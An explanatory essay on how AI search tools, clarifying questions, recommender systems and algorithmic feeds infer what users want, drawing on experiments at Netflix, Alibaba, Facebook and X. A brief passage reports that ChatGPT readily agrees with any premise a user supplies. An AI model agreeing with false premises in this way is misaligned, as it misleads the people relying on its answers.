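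The model also has to rewrite follow-up messages. If Ruth replies "something he can do sitting down", searching for those words alone would find little of use, so the model has to combine them with her first message into a query like "seated experience days for a 70-year-old man".

The company's instructions to the model also affect what it searches for. Willison summarises Anthropic's account of its research tool, in which a lead model splits a question into parts for several other models to search in parallel. Early versions sometimes created fifty of these other models for a simple question. They also chose pages written to rank well in search engines over more authoritative sources, until Anthropic added guidance on source quality.

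Users rarely see such changes. Promptwatch, a company that tracks chatbot answers, found that the share of ChatGPT's searches restricted to a particular website jumped from under 0.5% to 16–17% on 8 August 2026. The figure covers only the prompts that Promptwatch monitors, but it suggests that OpenAI changed where ChatGPT looks for information in a way users could not easily notice. In September 2025, Willison similarly complained that AI Mode showed that it was running five searches but not what they were.

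### Longer requests and faster answers

People seem to write more when they expect the system to use what they write. Mohan (2026) reports in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S* that the average AI Mode search is three times as long as a traditional one. AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users by May 2026, and its queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch. Searches beginning with "ideas for" and "where should I" were growing, and brainstorming queries had grown 30% faster than AI Mode queries overall. Kanchwala writes in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* that by October Google was reporting its fastest yearly growth in search queries for five years.

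Google's *Introducing AI Mode in the UK* gives the example of someone looking for things to do in Edinburgh with friends who are "big foodies who like music but also chill vibes". Few people would have typed a request like that into a search engine ten years ago.

Google's averages don't show that AI Mode causes people to say more, because people may take their more complicated questions there. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* by giving everyone the same tasks. They asked ninety people in the US to choose between two SUVs for an imaginary delivery business in each of five tasks. The better SUV was the one with more cargo space for its length. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

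Queries to the model contained an average of 3.4 relevant elements, such as a vehicle, a measurement or the calculation the person wanted, compared with 1.8 for ordinary search. So the tool led people to state more of their intent, and it also changed how well they did on the tasks.

| | Ordinary search | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average queries per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
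| Correct choices on the four easy tasks | 92% | 95% |
| Correct choices on the hard task | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The difference on the easy tasks was not statistically significant. For the hard task, the researchers deliberately picked a vehicle whose cargo space the model often got wrong. Of the 51 people using the model, 30 made only one query on that task. Twenty-three of those got a wrong answer, and all 23 chose the wrong vehicle. The two groups still rated their tools similarly reliable, so the people who got wrong answers apparently didn't realise it.

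GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and had no web access in this experiment, so the 47% is a poor guide to how often current systems mislead people. The lack of checking is more likely to persist with current systems. The Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions' *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making* describes a larger experiment, in which 1,503 people in the US used either ChatGPT or Google to choose a smartphone or a theme park. ChatGPT users were faster, and 59% of them picked the best theme park, compared with 39% of Google users. But only 12% of ChatGPT users visited another website, compared with 73% of Google users. Participants still preferred Google for future searches, which the institute attributed partly to habit and trust.

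Newer studies find smaller advantages. In *Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models* (2026), people searching in groups found the work less demanding with AI agents than with Google, but they were not significantly less frustrated or more confident in their performance. An agent that answered without consulting web pages did worse on completeness and reliability. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) tested AI summaries in an academic search engine with thirty people. Fifteen preferred search with the summaries, eight preferred it without them, and seven had no preference.

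In both shopping experiments, the researchers gave every participant the criteria for a good choice, because they needed a correct answer to score against. The results therefore show how well people can use AI search when their intent is clear. This limitation matters a lot for Ruth, because she has no such criteria and nobody can look up the right present for her father.

### Memory and unrequested suggestions

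A system that remembers earlier conversations can fill some gaps with facts about the user's life. If Ruth mentioned in the spring that her father had hurt his knee, the system could leave out walking holidays. *Google AI Mode Passes 1 Billion Monthly Users* reports that in May 2026 Google announced it was extending Personal Intelligence, a feature that uses personal information to tailor answers, to AI Mode users in nearly 200 countries.

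Memory can also make a wrong guess look well informed. Ruth's receipts might show that she bought her father whisky last Christmas, but not that his doctor has since told him to stop drinking. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests AI agents that operate a phone for someone, using tasks with missing details. The agent can work out some of these details from the user's history, but has to ask for those that only the user knows. Without special prompting, even the best agent obtained only 44.3% of the details it had to ask for.

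Some assistants now offer material without waiting for a new request. Google's planned "information agents" will scan the web in the background and send a written update. If Ruth asked one to watch for railway exhibitions near Leeds, it would work much like a subscription, except that a model would decide what was worth reporting. Daily Brief, a Gemini app feature mentioned by Pichai (2026) in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, is closer to a feed, since it prepares a digest before the user asks for anything that day. Pichai said that users love it, but gave no figures for how many use it or find it helpful. The app as a whole had 950 million monthly users.

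### Asking before answering

Taylor's reference librarian would have asked Ruth what her father was like. Language models can do the same, but many answer immediately. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Most models correctly identified 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous, but when simply asked a question, the models nearly always answered it. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of ambiguous questions, and giving them relevant web pages made them ask less.

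Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't act on it, and they attribute this to training that rewards answers people rate as helpful. The gap between recognising and acting is probably smaller than they report. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent recognition may just be a tendency to call questions ambiguous. The models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were also old by 2026 standards.

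Newer models vary widely in how often they ask clarifying questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with missing information, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Claude's single questions led to better results than GPT-5.2's repeated ones, although other differences between the models could explain this. *LHAW* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 tended to ask unnecessary questions, while Gemini models tended to ask too few.

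Giving a model more chances to ask has limited effect. In *InteractComp* (2025), raising the limit from five rounds of interaction to twenty increased GPT-5's average only from 1.14 to 1.90. Its accuracy rose from 14% to 20%, which is only three more correct answers on a set of fifty questions. Training appears to help more. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a training method that led a model to ask for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. The model correctly decided whether to ask on 84% of all instructions, vague and clear.

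A clarifying question also has to produce a useful answer. *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) tested 518 underspecified research requests, using a simulated user with a hidden description of the intended request. In about two thirds of cases, asking one clarifying question gave the system nothing it could use. Questions about location were especially unproductive, but made up half of the questions Gemini asked.

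Suppose a model's best guess would suit Ruth 40% of the time, and a useful reply from her would raise that to 70%. If only one clarifying question in three gets a useful reply, asking improves her chances by an average of ten percentage points. That may not be worth the interruption when she can reject a list of ideas in a few seconds, but it probably is if an agent is about to spend her money.

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people seldom asked for clarification when someone's wording was ambiguous. When they did ask, they often acted first and then checked whether they had done the right thing. An AI system can do something similar by showing Ruth a few different kinds of present and letting her react.

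The simulated user in *Clarify-Then-Search* could not react in this way. It could report only what was in its description, and it answered "unknown" to every other question. A real person might never have thought about whether her father would prefer a day out until somebody asked, and then know the answer at once. Tests of this kind therefore miss what may be the main benefit of a conversation for someone with a vague request.

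### Forming an intent or accepting a guess

Every's *Vibes-based Search* (2024) made an early case for conversation as a better way to search. Like Taylor, it argued that people lose something when they turn a vague thought into a query. A person can ask a language model for Icelandic hikes "under five miles" that are "kinda epic". A filter could enforce the distance limit but not the looser wish, and the person doesn't have to separate them.

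Conversation could help Ruth even more after the first answer. If the model suggests a hot-air balloon flight, she may realise that her father hates being the centre of attention. Telling the model this makes her request more precise than anything she could have typed at the start. An ordinary search engine also lets people revise a query, but they have to work out which new words will produce the change they want.

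This only works if she replies. Spatharioti and colleagues found that no one who received a wrong answer tried to refine the query or look up the figures separately. Real browsing data suggest most people don't check sources either. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked a source cited in an AI Overview in only about 1% of visits. On pages with an overview, they also clicked fewer links overall and were more likely to end their browsing session than on pages without one. Some had presumably found what they needed, but the data can't distinguish them from people who accepted a poor answer or gave up.

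A fluent answer may also leave the user's assumptions unchallenged. Willison quotes the writer Ben Stolovitz, who finds that ChatGPT "readily agrees with any premise you hand it" and supplies citations. Ruth assumes that her father has everything, but a friend who had recently been in his kitchen might tell her that he needs a new kettle.

The evidence that people accept a search system's guesses is stronger than the evidence that conversation helps them discover what they want. Experiments and browsing records support the claim about guesses, though some of the experiments used old models. The case for conversation is mostly a plausible argument, supported by the finding that people put more into their queries when a language model will read them.

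The way an answer is displayed can make people more careful. In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured numbers red when the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. On the hard task, 53% of people who saw these warnings chose correctly, compared with 26% of those who saw plain text. Many of them had noticed the red numbers and searched again. They rated the experience slightly lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

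The weak point in Ruth's list of presents is what the model has assumed about her father, so colouring doubtful numbers would not help her much. Engraved whisky glasses might be popular with men of seventy, but the model may have no information about whether he drinks. A line above the list saying "I've assumed he'd enjoy a day out more than another object" would give her an assumption to correct, but the experiment tested only warnings about facts.

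## How much more do people use a system that infers their interests?

According to a much-quoted estimate, about 80% of viewing on Netflix starts from a recommendation. The estimate comes from a 2015 article by Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, and Netflix has replaced much of its recommender since then. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same figure to the first half of 2026, when people watched nearly 97 billion hours.

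Even if the share still holds, viewing wouldn't fall by 80% without recommendations. Suppose Ruth has been waiting for a new season of her Danish crime series, and she presses play when it appears at the top of her screen. She would have searched for it by name if she hadn't seen it there, but the play still counts towards the recommender's share.

*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) examined how often Amazon's recommendations led people to products they would not have visited otherwise. It used records of 23 million visits by people who had installed the Bing toolbar. The researchers looked for moments when interest in one product jumped while interest in the product recommended beside it stayed constant, so any extra visits to the second product were probably due to the recommendation. They concluded that at least 75% of the clicks on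 recommendations would probably have happened anyway.

A company can more directly measure what its recommender adds by changing it for a random group of people and comparing them with everyone else.

### Two months of improvements at Netflix

Aridor and colleagues report a 60-day experiment on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers, run between February and April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start. The other, like most subscribers, got each improvement as Netflix released it. Companies call this a *holdback* test because they hold new versions back from some users.

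The improvements were routine. Engineers changed the ranking model and how it was trained, gave different weights to actions such as finishing a programme or pressing thumbs up, added specialised rankers for parts of the app, and updated the models' training data. The table compares the group with the improvements to the group without them.

| Measure | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Hours watched | +0.37% |
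| Plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Plays per visit | +0.47% |
| Share of plays from recommendations (first play of each session) | +0.5% |

These are relative changes, so in the last row a share of 50% would become 50.25%. With a 0.37% increase, somebody who watches an hour a day would watch about 13 minutes more over the two months. Across Netflix's audience, 0.37% of 97 billion hours is about 360 million hours.

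A gain was expected, because Netflix had already tested each change separately. The experiment mainly shows how large the combined effect is and whether it lasts. Weekly estimates stayed level or rose during the test, so people didn't simply try the new suggestions and lose interest. Because the two versions were identical at the start, the 60-day averages may understate the final difference between them.

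All six authors worked for Netflix during the project. Random assignment and the very large sample make chance an unlikely explanation for the gains, but Netflix chose which experiment to study and controls the data.

### Why moderately popular titles gained

With the improved system, both recommendations and plays moved from the most-played 5% of titles, which Aridor and colleagues called superstars, to the middle tail, which is the rest of the top half. The long tail, the least-played half of titles, hardly changed.

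They also measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which squares each title's share of the total and adds the results. Ten equally popular titles would give 0.1, and twenty would give 0.05. The index fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. Plays probably changed less because people can ignore the homepage and search for a hit.

No one had programmed the system to favour moderately popular titles. Aridor and colleagues explain the shift towards them with a simple model in which each person has one title that suits them best. If the system has enough evidence to identify that title, it recommends it. Otherwise it recommends a hit, which is a sensible choice because many people like it and the system has plenty of data on who does.

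In an invented group of 1,000 people, a hit is the best choice for 600, a middle-tail title for 350 and a niche title for 50. Suppose the older system correctly identifies 60% of the middle-tail group and 10% of the niche group, and better inference raises these figures to 66% and 14%.

| | Older system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| People shown a hit | 785 | 762 |
| People shown their middle-tail title | 210 | 231 |
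| People shown their niche title | 5 | 7 |

The hits lose 23 recommendations, and 21 of those go to the middle tail. People who wanted a hit were already getting one, so there was little to gain among them. Niche titles have too few viewers to learn from and too few people who would like them best. Total viewing also rises, because some of the 23 people would have turned down the hit and watched nothing.

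The model partly assumes the result it is meant to explain, because one of its premises is that better inference helps the middle tail most. An appendix shows that this premise holds for systems that are already fairly accurate, but not for all systems. The experiment's results are consistent with the model's explanation but don't rule out others. The pattern might be different for a new service with little data.

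The average quality of the matches did not clearly improve. People gave 0.57% more thumbs up and watched 1.3% more titles for at least 30 minutes (or to the end, if the title was shorter). But they also started more titles, and the proportions that they watched for 30 minutes and gave a thumbs up both fell slightly. The proportions reaching 15 and 45 minutes didn't change measurably.

One possible reason is that the extra plays were marginal. In both groups, the more titles people played, the less well the later ones suited them. A recommender that leads Ruth to try a ninth programme can therefore lower the average quality of her matches even if it improves the first eight. When the researchers tried to correct for this, they couldn't tell whether the matches had become better or worse. The experiment is good evidence that people watched more, but it doesn't show whether they were better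 off.

### What an older recommender would cost

Netflix is unlikely to switch millions of people to a recommender from 2015 as an experiment, so Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated the effect of such a switch with a model of how people choose what to watch. They fitted the model to 35 days of viewing by about two million American subscribers, who could choose from around 7,000 titles.

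The model gives each title a weight for each person on each day:

weight = exp(match with the person's tastes + bonus if the title is recommended)

The match comes from embeddings based on what the person has watched, and the bonus depends on where the title appears on the screen. Watching nothing on Netflix has a weight of 1. The chance that the person plays something is the sum of the titles' weights divided by one more than that sum.

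Suppose there are only two titles, and without recommendations the boat series has a weight of 0.8 for Ruth, the latest hit 0.2, and watching nothing 1. Her chance of watching something is then 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. If a recommendation triples a title's weight, recommending the hit raises her chance to 1.4 ÷ 2.4, or 58%, and recommending the boat series raises it to 2.6 ÷ 3.6, or 72%. Knowing her tastes therefore adds about 14 percentage points.

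Zielnicki and colleagues then simulated the same subscribers with other recommenders. *Matrix factorization*, the approach Netflix used about ten years earlier, gives each user and each title an embedding, as in Ruth's two-number example. In the table, engagement means the chance that a subscriber plays anything on a given day.

| Replacement for the current system | Engagement | Concentration of viewing |
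|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% |
| The same popular titles for everybody | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

Replacing the recommendations with random suggestions would cut engagement by only 16%, because people could still search, continue a series they had started, or find something tolerable in the random rows. The 80% share is therefore a poor measure of what recommendations add.

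Netflix bases its recommendations on people's tastes, so it was hard to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of those tastes. The researchers compared people with similar histories who were shown different titles, partly because the system tries out different recommendations. They assumed that any remaining differences in what people were shown were unrelated to their tastes.

The model was checked against a five-week experiment in which Netflix showed some categories more often and others less often to eight groups of about a million people each. The model's predictions of where viewing would shift correlated strongly with the results (0.86). But the changes were no bigger than those Netflix makes in routine tests. Replacing the entire recommender would be a much larger change, and the experiment did not test the model's predictions for a change of that size.

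The estimates could be wrong in either direction. Subscribers follow suggestions partly because past ones were good, and the model holds that trust constant even when the suggestions become random. Zielnicki and colleagues therefore think their estimates probably understate the losses. But they used a plain, untuned version of matrix factorization, so a well-run system from 2015 might have lost less than 4%. Five of the six researchers were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth was a paid contractor.

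The same model separates the effect of good targeting from the effect of exposure alone. Suppose 10 in 10,000 average subscribers would play a certain title on a day when Netflix didn't recommend it. That figure is invented, but the rest of this table follows from the paper's averages.

| Plays per 10,000 people | Without the recommendation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Average subscribers | 10 | 30 |
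| Subscribers to whom Netflix recommends the title | 161 | 304 |

The gap between 10 and 304 plays has three parts. *Selection* accounts for 51.3% of it, because the people Netflix picks were more likely to watch anyway (161 plays instead of 10). *Exposure* accounts for 6.8%, because showing the title to anybody adds 20 plays. *Targeting* accounts for 41.9%, because showing it to the people Netflix picked adds 143 plays, which is 123 more than showing it to anybody.

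Good targeting matters about six times as much as exposure, and roughly half the gap is not an effect of recommendation. Part of the targeting result comes from the form of the model, which gives a title the same bonus for every viewer. Tripling a small weight adds fewer plays than tripling a larger one. It is plausible that recommendations work best on people who already lean towards a title, but the model would tend to produce that finding whether or not it were true.

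### An online shop without personal data

*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which the Chinese company Alibaba removed personalisation completely for half of the 555,800 customers who opened its shopping app's homepage. For that half, the recommender could not use their demographics or anything they had previously viewed, clicked or bought. It could still use data about products and sellers, so it mostly recommended whatever was popular. Three of the five authors worked for Alibaba.

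In *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) used the same data to study what customers did next. They report that the experiment lasted for part of one ordinary day in the summer of 2019. The table gives the changes they found, and the last column adds up their averages for the two channels.

| | Homepage recommendations | Search | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
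| Products seen | −33.4% | +7.1% | −13% |
| Clicks | −83.6% | +6.3% | −40% |
| Sales by value | −81.1% | +6.4% | −5% |

Sales from homepage recommendations collapsed, but those recommendations had produced only 13% of the sales in the two channels. The other 87% came from search, where customers stated what they wanted, and which the experiment did not change. Because search was so much larger, a 6.4% rise in its sales made up for about half of the loss. The estimate for search sales is imprecise, so the combined loss could be close to zero or as much as about 11%.

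Sun and colleagues found that the losses were greatest for niche merchants. USC Marshall (2023), Sun's business school, reports that purchases fell most among women, newer customers and people from smaller towns. A list of bestsellers suits an average customer, so when the recommender has no information about people, they lose more the less they resemble that customer.

People's searches help to separate stated intents from unstated needs. Without personal data, the homepage showed 91% fewer clothes. Across the categories that lost space, people searched 10% more in the one they had clicked on most during the previous month, and their queries became slightly longer and more specific. They apparently knew what they wanted but had not needed to type it because the recommender had been showing it to them. Recommendations fell just as steeply in categories that they rarely clicked on, but they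 did not search those categories any more than usual.

Furniture and groceries appeal to almost everyone, so the homepage showed more than four times as many of them. Searches for both rose by 26%, although the search engine had not changed. Among people who had not favoured these categories before, the share of searches using only a general term rose from 18.8% to 21.2%. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that people were forming new wants, since someone who has just started to think about cushions will not yet have a particular one in mind.

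The furniture result fits the idea that people often discover what they want only by seeing it. It also fits the simpler explanation that people want more of whatever a shop shows them. The experiment can't show whether the homepage revealed needs people already had or created new ones.

One day is also too short to show how customers would adapt to a poor homepage. Over time, they might learn to go straight to the search box, which would reduce the loss, or open the app less often, which would increase it.

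### Feeds in time order

The Netflix and Alibaba comparisons don't directly test learned systems against intent-based interfaces. The holdback test compared two learned systems, and a bestseller list isn't based on anything the user asked for. A chronological feed of followed accounts is based on stated intent, because users chose the accounts. Two research teams have compared such feeds with the platforms' algorithmic feeds.

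In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in cooperation with their owner, Meta. For three months, some consenting users got a feed with the newest posts first instead of the default algorithmic feed. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active there. Fortune (2023) reports that they spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites, so many apparently replaced one algorithmic feed with another.

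The loss of inference may not explain the whole drop in use. Time order also increased the share of political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. People who have relied on an algorithm for years may follow hundreds of accounts whose posts it hides, so a sudden switch to time order could show them many posts from accounts they never had a reason to unfollow.

An experiment on X avoids some of this difficulty because it included people who already used the time-ordered feed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues worked independently of the company and paid 4,965 American users to stay on one of its two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Before the experiment, 76% used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the time-ordered one. The researchers assigned the feeds at random, so some people from each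 group had to switch.

| | Time order to algorithm | Algorithm to time order |
|---|---|---|
| Change in engagement, in standard deviations | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.03 to 0.25 | −0.12 to 0.01 |
| Change in share using X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |

Each column compares people who switched with similar people who did not. A rise of 0.14 standard deviations would move an average user from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. This effect is modest, and it is based on survey answers, not X's own records. About 15% of participants said they had not kept to their assigned feed most of the time, so the measured effects are probably smaller than the true ones.

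The first column is more informative for the argument about intent. These people had been using a feed that shows only the accounts they chose. It was not the default, so presumably many of them preferred it. They still used X more after they were switched to the algorithmic feed. Untidy lists, which may have affected the Facebook result, are a less likely explanation here.

Switching the algorithm off had a smaller estimated effect, which could have been zero. The two confidence intervals are wide enough that the effects of switching it on and off could be the same size. If the difference is real, one reason may be that people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm, so their time-ordered feed still benefits from its earlier suggestions.

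Neither experiment found that switching to a chronological feed changed political attitudes, but switching to X's algorithmic feed made people's views on policy and current events more conservative.

### Why improvement and removal give such different figures

Two months of work at Netflix increased the number of days on which people played something by 0.21%, while removing personal data from Alibaba's homepage cut its sales by 81%. These effects differ so much mainly because much of the benefit comes from fairly simple inference. If the current Netflix system scores 100 for engagement, Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that popularity ranking would score 88 and matrix factorization 96. A method from about 2015 therefore already provided two thirds of the gain from personalisation over popularity ranking.

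A few evenings of viewing are enough to show that Ruth likes crime dramas, which immediately rules out thousands of poor suggestions. After that, a better model helps only when it suggests something different from the old model and she responds differently. On most evenings both models probably offer her something she is happy to watch, so those evenings add nothing to the measured difference.

Small gains can still add up. Aridor and colleagues note that 0.21% is about 5% of the estimated 4% loss from going back to matrix factorization. At that pace, Netflix would gain the full 4% in a little over three years, but it took about ten. Either progress was unusually fast in early 2025, or later improvements replace some of the gains from earlier ones, or the simulation understates how much the system has improved.

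The figures also have different denominators. Alibaba's 81% loss is for one list on one screen, and it shrinks to about 5% once search is included. Netflix's figures cover all viewing on the service, including what people find through search. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Jugovac, 2019) mentions a company whose sales fell by 17% when it removed its recommendations for a week. It also describes a news site where a better method seemed to raise the click rate by 35%, but in a further test the site had changed the position and size of the recommendation box, which alone can affect how often people click.

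How much use a platform loses also depends on what alternatives its users have. Alibaba's customers had a search box on the same screen, so much of their spending stayed with the company. People who found Facebook's chronological feed dull could open TikTok on the same phone.

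## Does heavier use mean that people got what they wanted?

Ruth's three late episodes count as heavier use whether or not she regrets them in the morning. A company that concludes from plays, clicks and hours that its feed serves people better is assuming that people keep watching because they want to.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

A platform can misread its users even if it sincerely wants to make them happy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates this with a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl because the guest seems to love chips, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away.

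In their mathematical model, two selves share control of a person. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and its judgement counts as what the person really wants. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If that item appeals to it, the person goes on to the next one, and the reflective self gets no chance to decide whether to leave. The model has four quantities.

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
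- *W* is the value of whatever else the person could do in the same time.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self's interest continues.
- *p* is the chance, after each item, that impulse carries the person on to the next.

A session starts with items that the person wants. If the person has a probability q of staying interested after each item, this part of the session lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, or ten items when q is 90%. Each item gives the person value v but takes up time worth W, so this part of the session is worth (v − W)/(1 − q) on average.

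After that, the reflective self would like to leave but has to wait for an item that doesn't trigger an impulse. The chance of at least one unwanted item is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on. The average number is therefore p + p² + p³ + …, which equals p/(1 − p). These items have no value to the reflective self and still cost W each. Adding the two parts together gives the person's expected utility, or net benefit, and the expected length of the session:

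utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Suppose Ruth watches short videos in bed, with v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9. The table shows what happens as the videos become harder to stop watching.

| p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |

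Her sessions become 50% longer while her benefit falls to zero. If p rises above 5/6, her reflective self expects opening the app to leave her worse off, so she stops using it. A company that tracked only session length would see steady growth until she quit.

### Why session data cannot settle it

Now suppose that p stays at 0 and the company finds videos on subjects that hold Ruth's interest for longer, so that q rises from 0.9 to 13/14. Her sessions again grow from 10 items to 14, but her utility rises from 5 to 7, whereas it fell to 1 with the more impulsive feed.

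Looking at the full spread of session lengths doesn't necessarily help, because p and q affect length in the same way. If v is 3 and W is 1, a feed with q = 0.9 and p = 0.8 gives Ruth a utility of 16, while a feed with q = 0.8 and p = 0.9 gives her only 1. Both produce sessions that average 14 items, with the same proportion of sessions at every length, but she wanted more of each session on the first feed.

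A stronger pull isn't always bad for Ruth, since videos that are hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. Starting from the numbers in the table, if v rises by 0.05 for every 0.1 increase in p, her utility climbs from 5 at p = 0 to 6.5 at p = 0.5, then falls back to 5 at p = 0.8. So a company could be right to treat longer sessions as good news at first, but wrong to keep doing so as p rises.

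Longer use can also be a misleading sign of value when impulse plays no part. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a long series of instructional videos that teaches what one short video could. If the short version has v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, and the long one has v = 1.2 and q = 0.95, people watch twice as many items with the long version, but their utility drops from 5 to 4.

The model simplifies a great deal by drawing every item independently from the same mix, ignoring habits, and assuming that people know what a visit is worth to them on average. It also treats the reflective self as always right, which is as much a philosophical choice as a psychological one. The model proves that heavier use can go with lower benefit, but finding out how often this happens requires evidence about real people.

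### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Asking people about individual posts is one way to find out whether they got what they wanted. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension covered each person's screen while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

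The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Author is hostile to the reader's political opponents | not asked | +0.24 |

Overall, people valued the algorithm's choices slightly more than those of a chronological feed. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move an average tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The algorithm had a much larger effect on use. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis in which users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. By users' own ratings, then,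 better tweets explain little of the extra use.

The engagement-based algorithm chose political tweets that were angrier and more partisan than the newest ones, and readers said they wanted them less. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to make people happier and less angry, since a company wants its users to come back. Across all tweets, readers did report more happiness (+0.12), but they also reported more of every other emotion the survey covered, including anger.

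The comparison has limits. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they judged tweets from a single moment in a survey rather than during normal use of the feed. Their chronological feeds also partly reflected the algorithm's earlier suggestions, as in the later experiment on X.

X has since replaced the algorithm, but newer research suggests the same conclusion. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared each person's For You feed with the posts from accounts they followed. Posts that clashed with a person's values were more likely to appear in For You than posts that matched them. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the feed showed more provocative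 posts to Democrats, for reasons that remain unclear.

People may well want to read views they oppose, so a post that clashes with their values isn't necessarily unwelcome. The tweet-by-tweet ratings from 2023 are therefore better evidence of what users wanted. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports a milder mismatch. When participants chose which values to rank their feeds by, the new order didn't correlate with the engagement-based one. The engagement-based order therefore didn't reflect those values, but it didn't consistently work against them either.

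Researchers tested whether people would enjoy a less provocative feed on the social network Bluesky (Northwestern, 2026). They gave people one of three feeds for two months and surveyed them every week. One feed imitated the engagement ranking of large platforms, one was chronological, and one reduced the influence of toxic posts and of people who post constantly. After the US election, people with the less toxic feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed. Northwestern notes that Bluesky's users lean left and that two months is a short time, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

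### How much time people would rather not spend

A person can be happy to see each of a hundred tweets and still regret the hour spent reading them. Ratings of single posts provide some information about v in the model, but none about W.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured unwanted time more directly in *Digital Addiction*. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use it to set a daily time limit for each of their apps. New limits took effect the next day, and most people could not override them immediately. People therefore had to choose their limits before they were tempted, so in the model's terms the reflective self made the decision.

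Limits were optional, but 78% of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks of the study. The group's use of the six apps fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. This is hard to explain if people wanted to spend as much time on the apps as they did.

The researchers also offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These people cut 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less had apparently weakened the habit.

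Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model. They estimate that without self-control problems, people would spend 48 fewer minutes a day on the apps, a reduction of 31%. This is more than double the 22-minute reduction measured with the limits, because overuse today also strengthens the habit later. The 22-minute figure is more reliable, since the 48-minute estimate depends on assumptions about how habits build up and fade.

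People vary widely around the average. In a policy paper also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% of participants did not want to change how long they spent on their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut their time by more than a fifth. Heavy use therefore seems to have suited many people but not others, and a company that looks only at averages could easily miss this difference.

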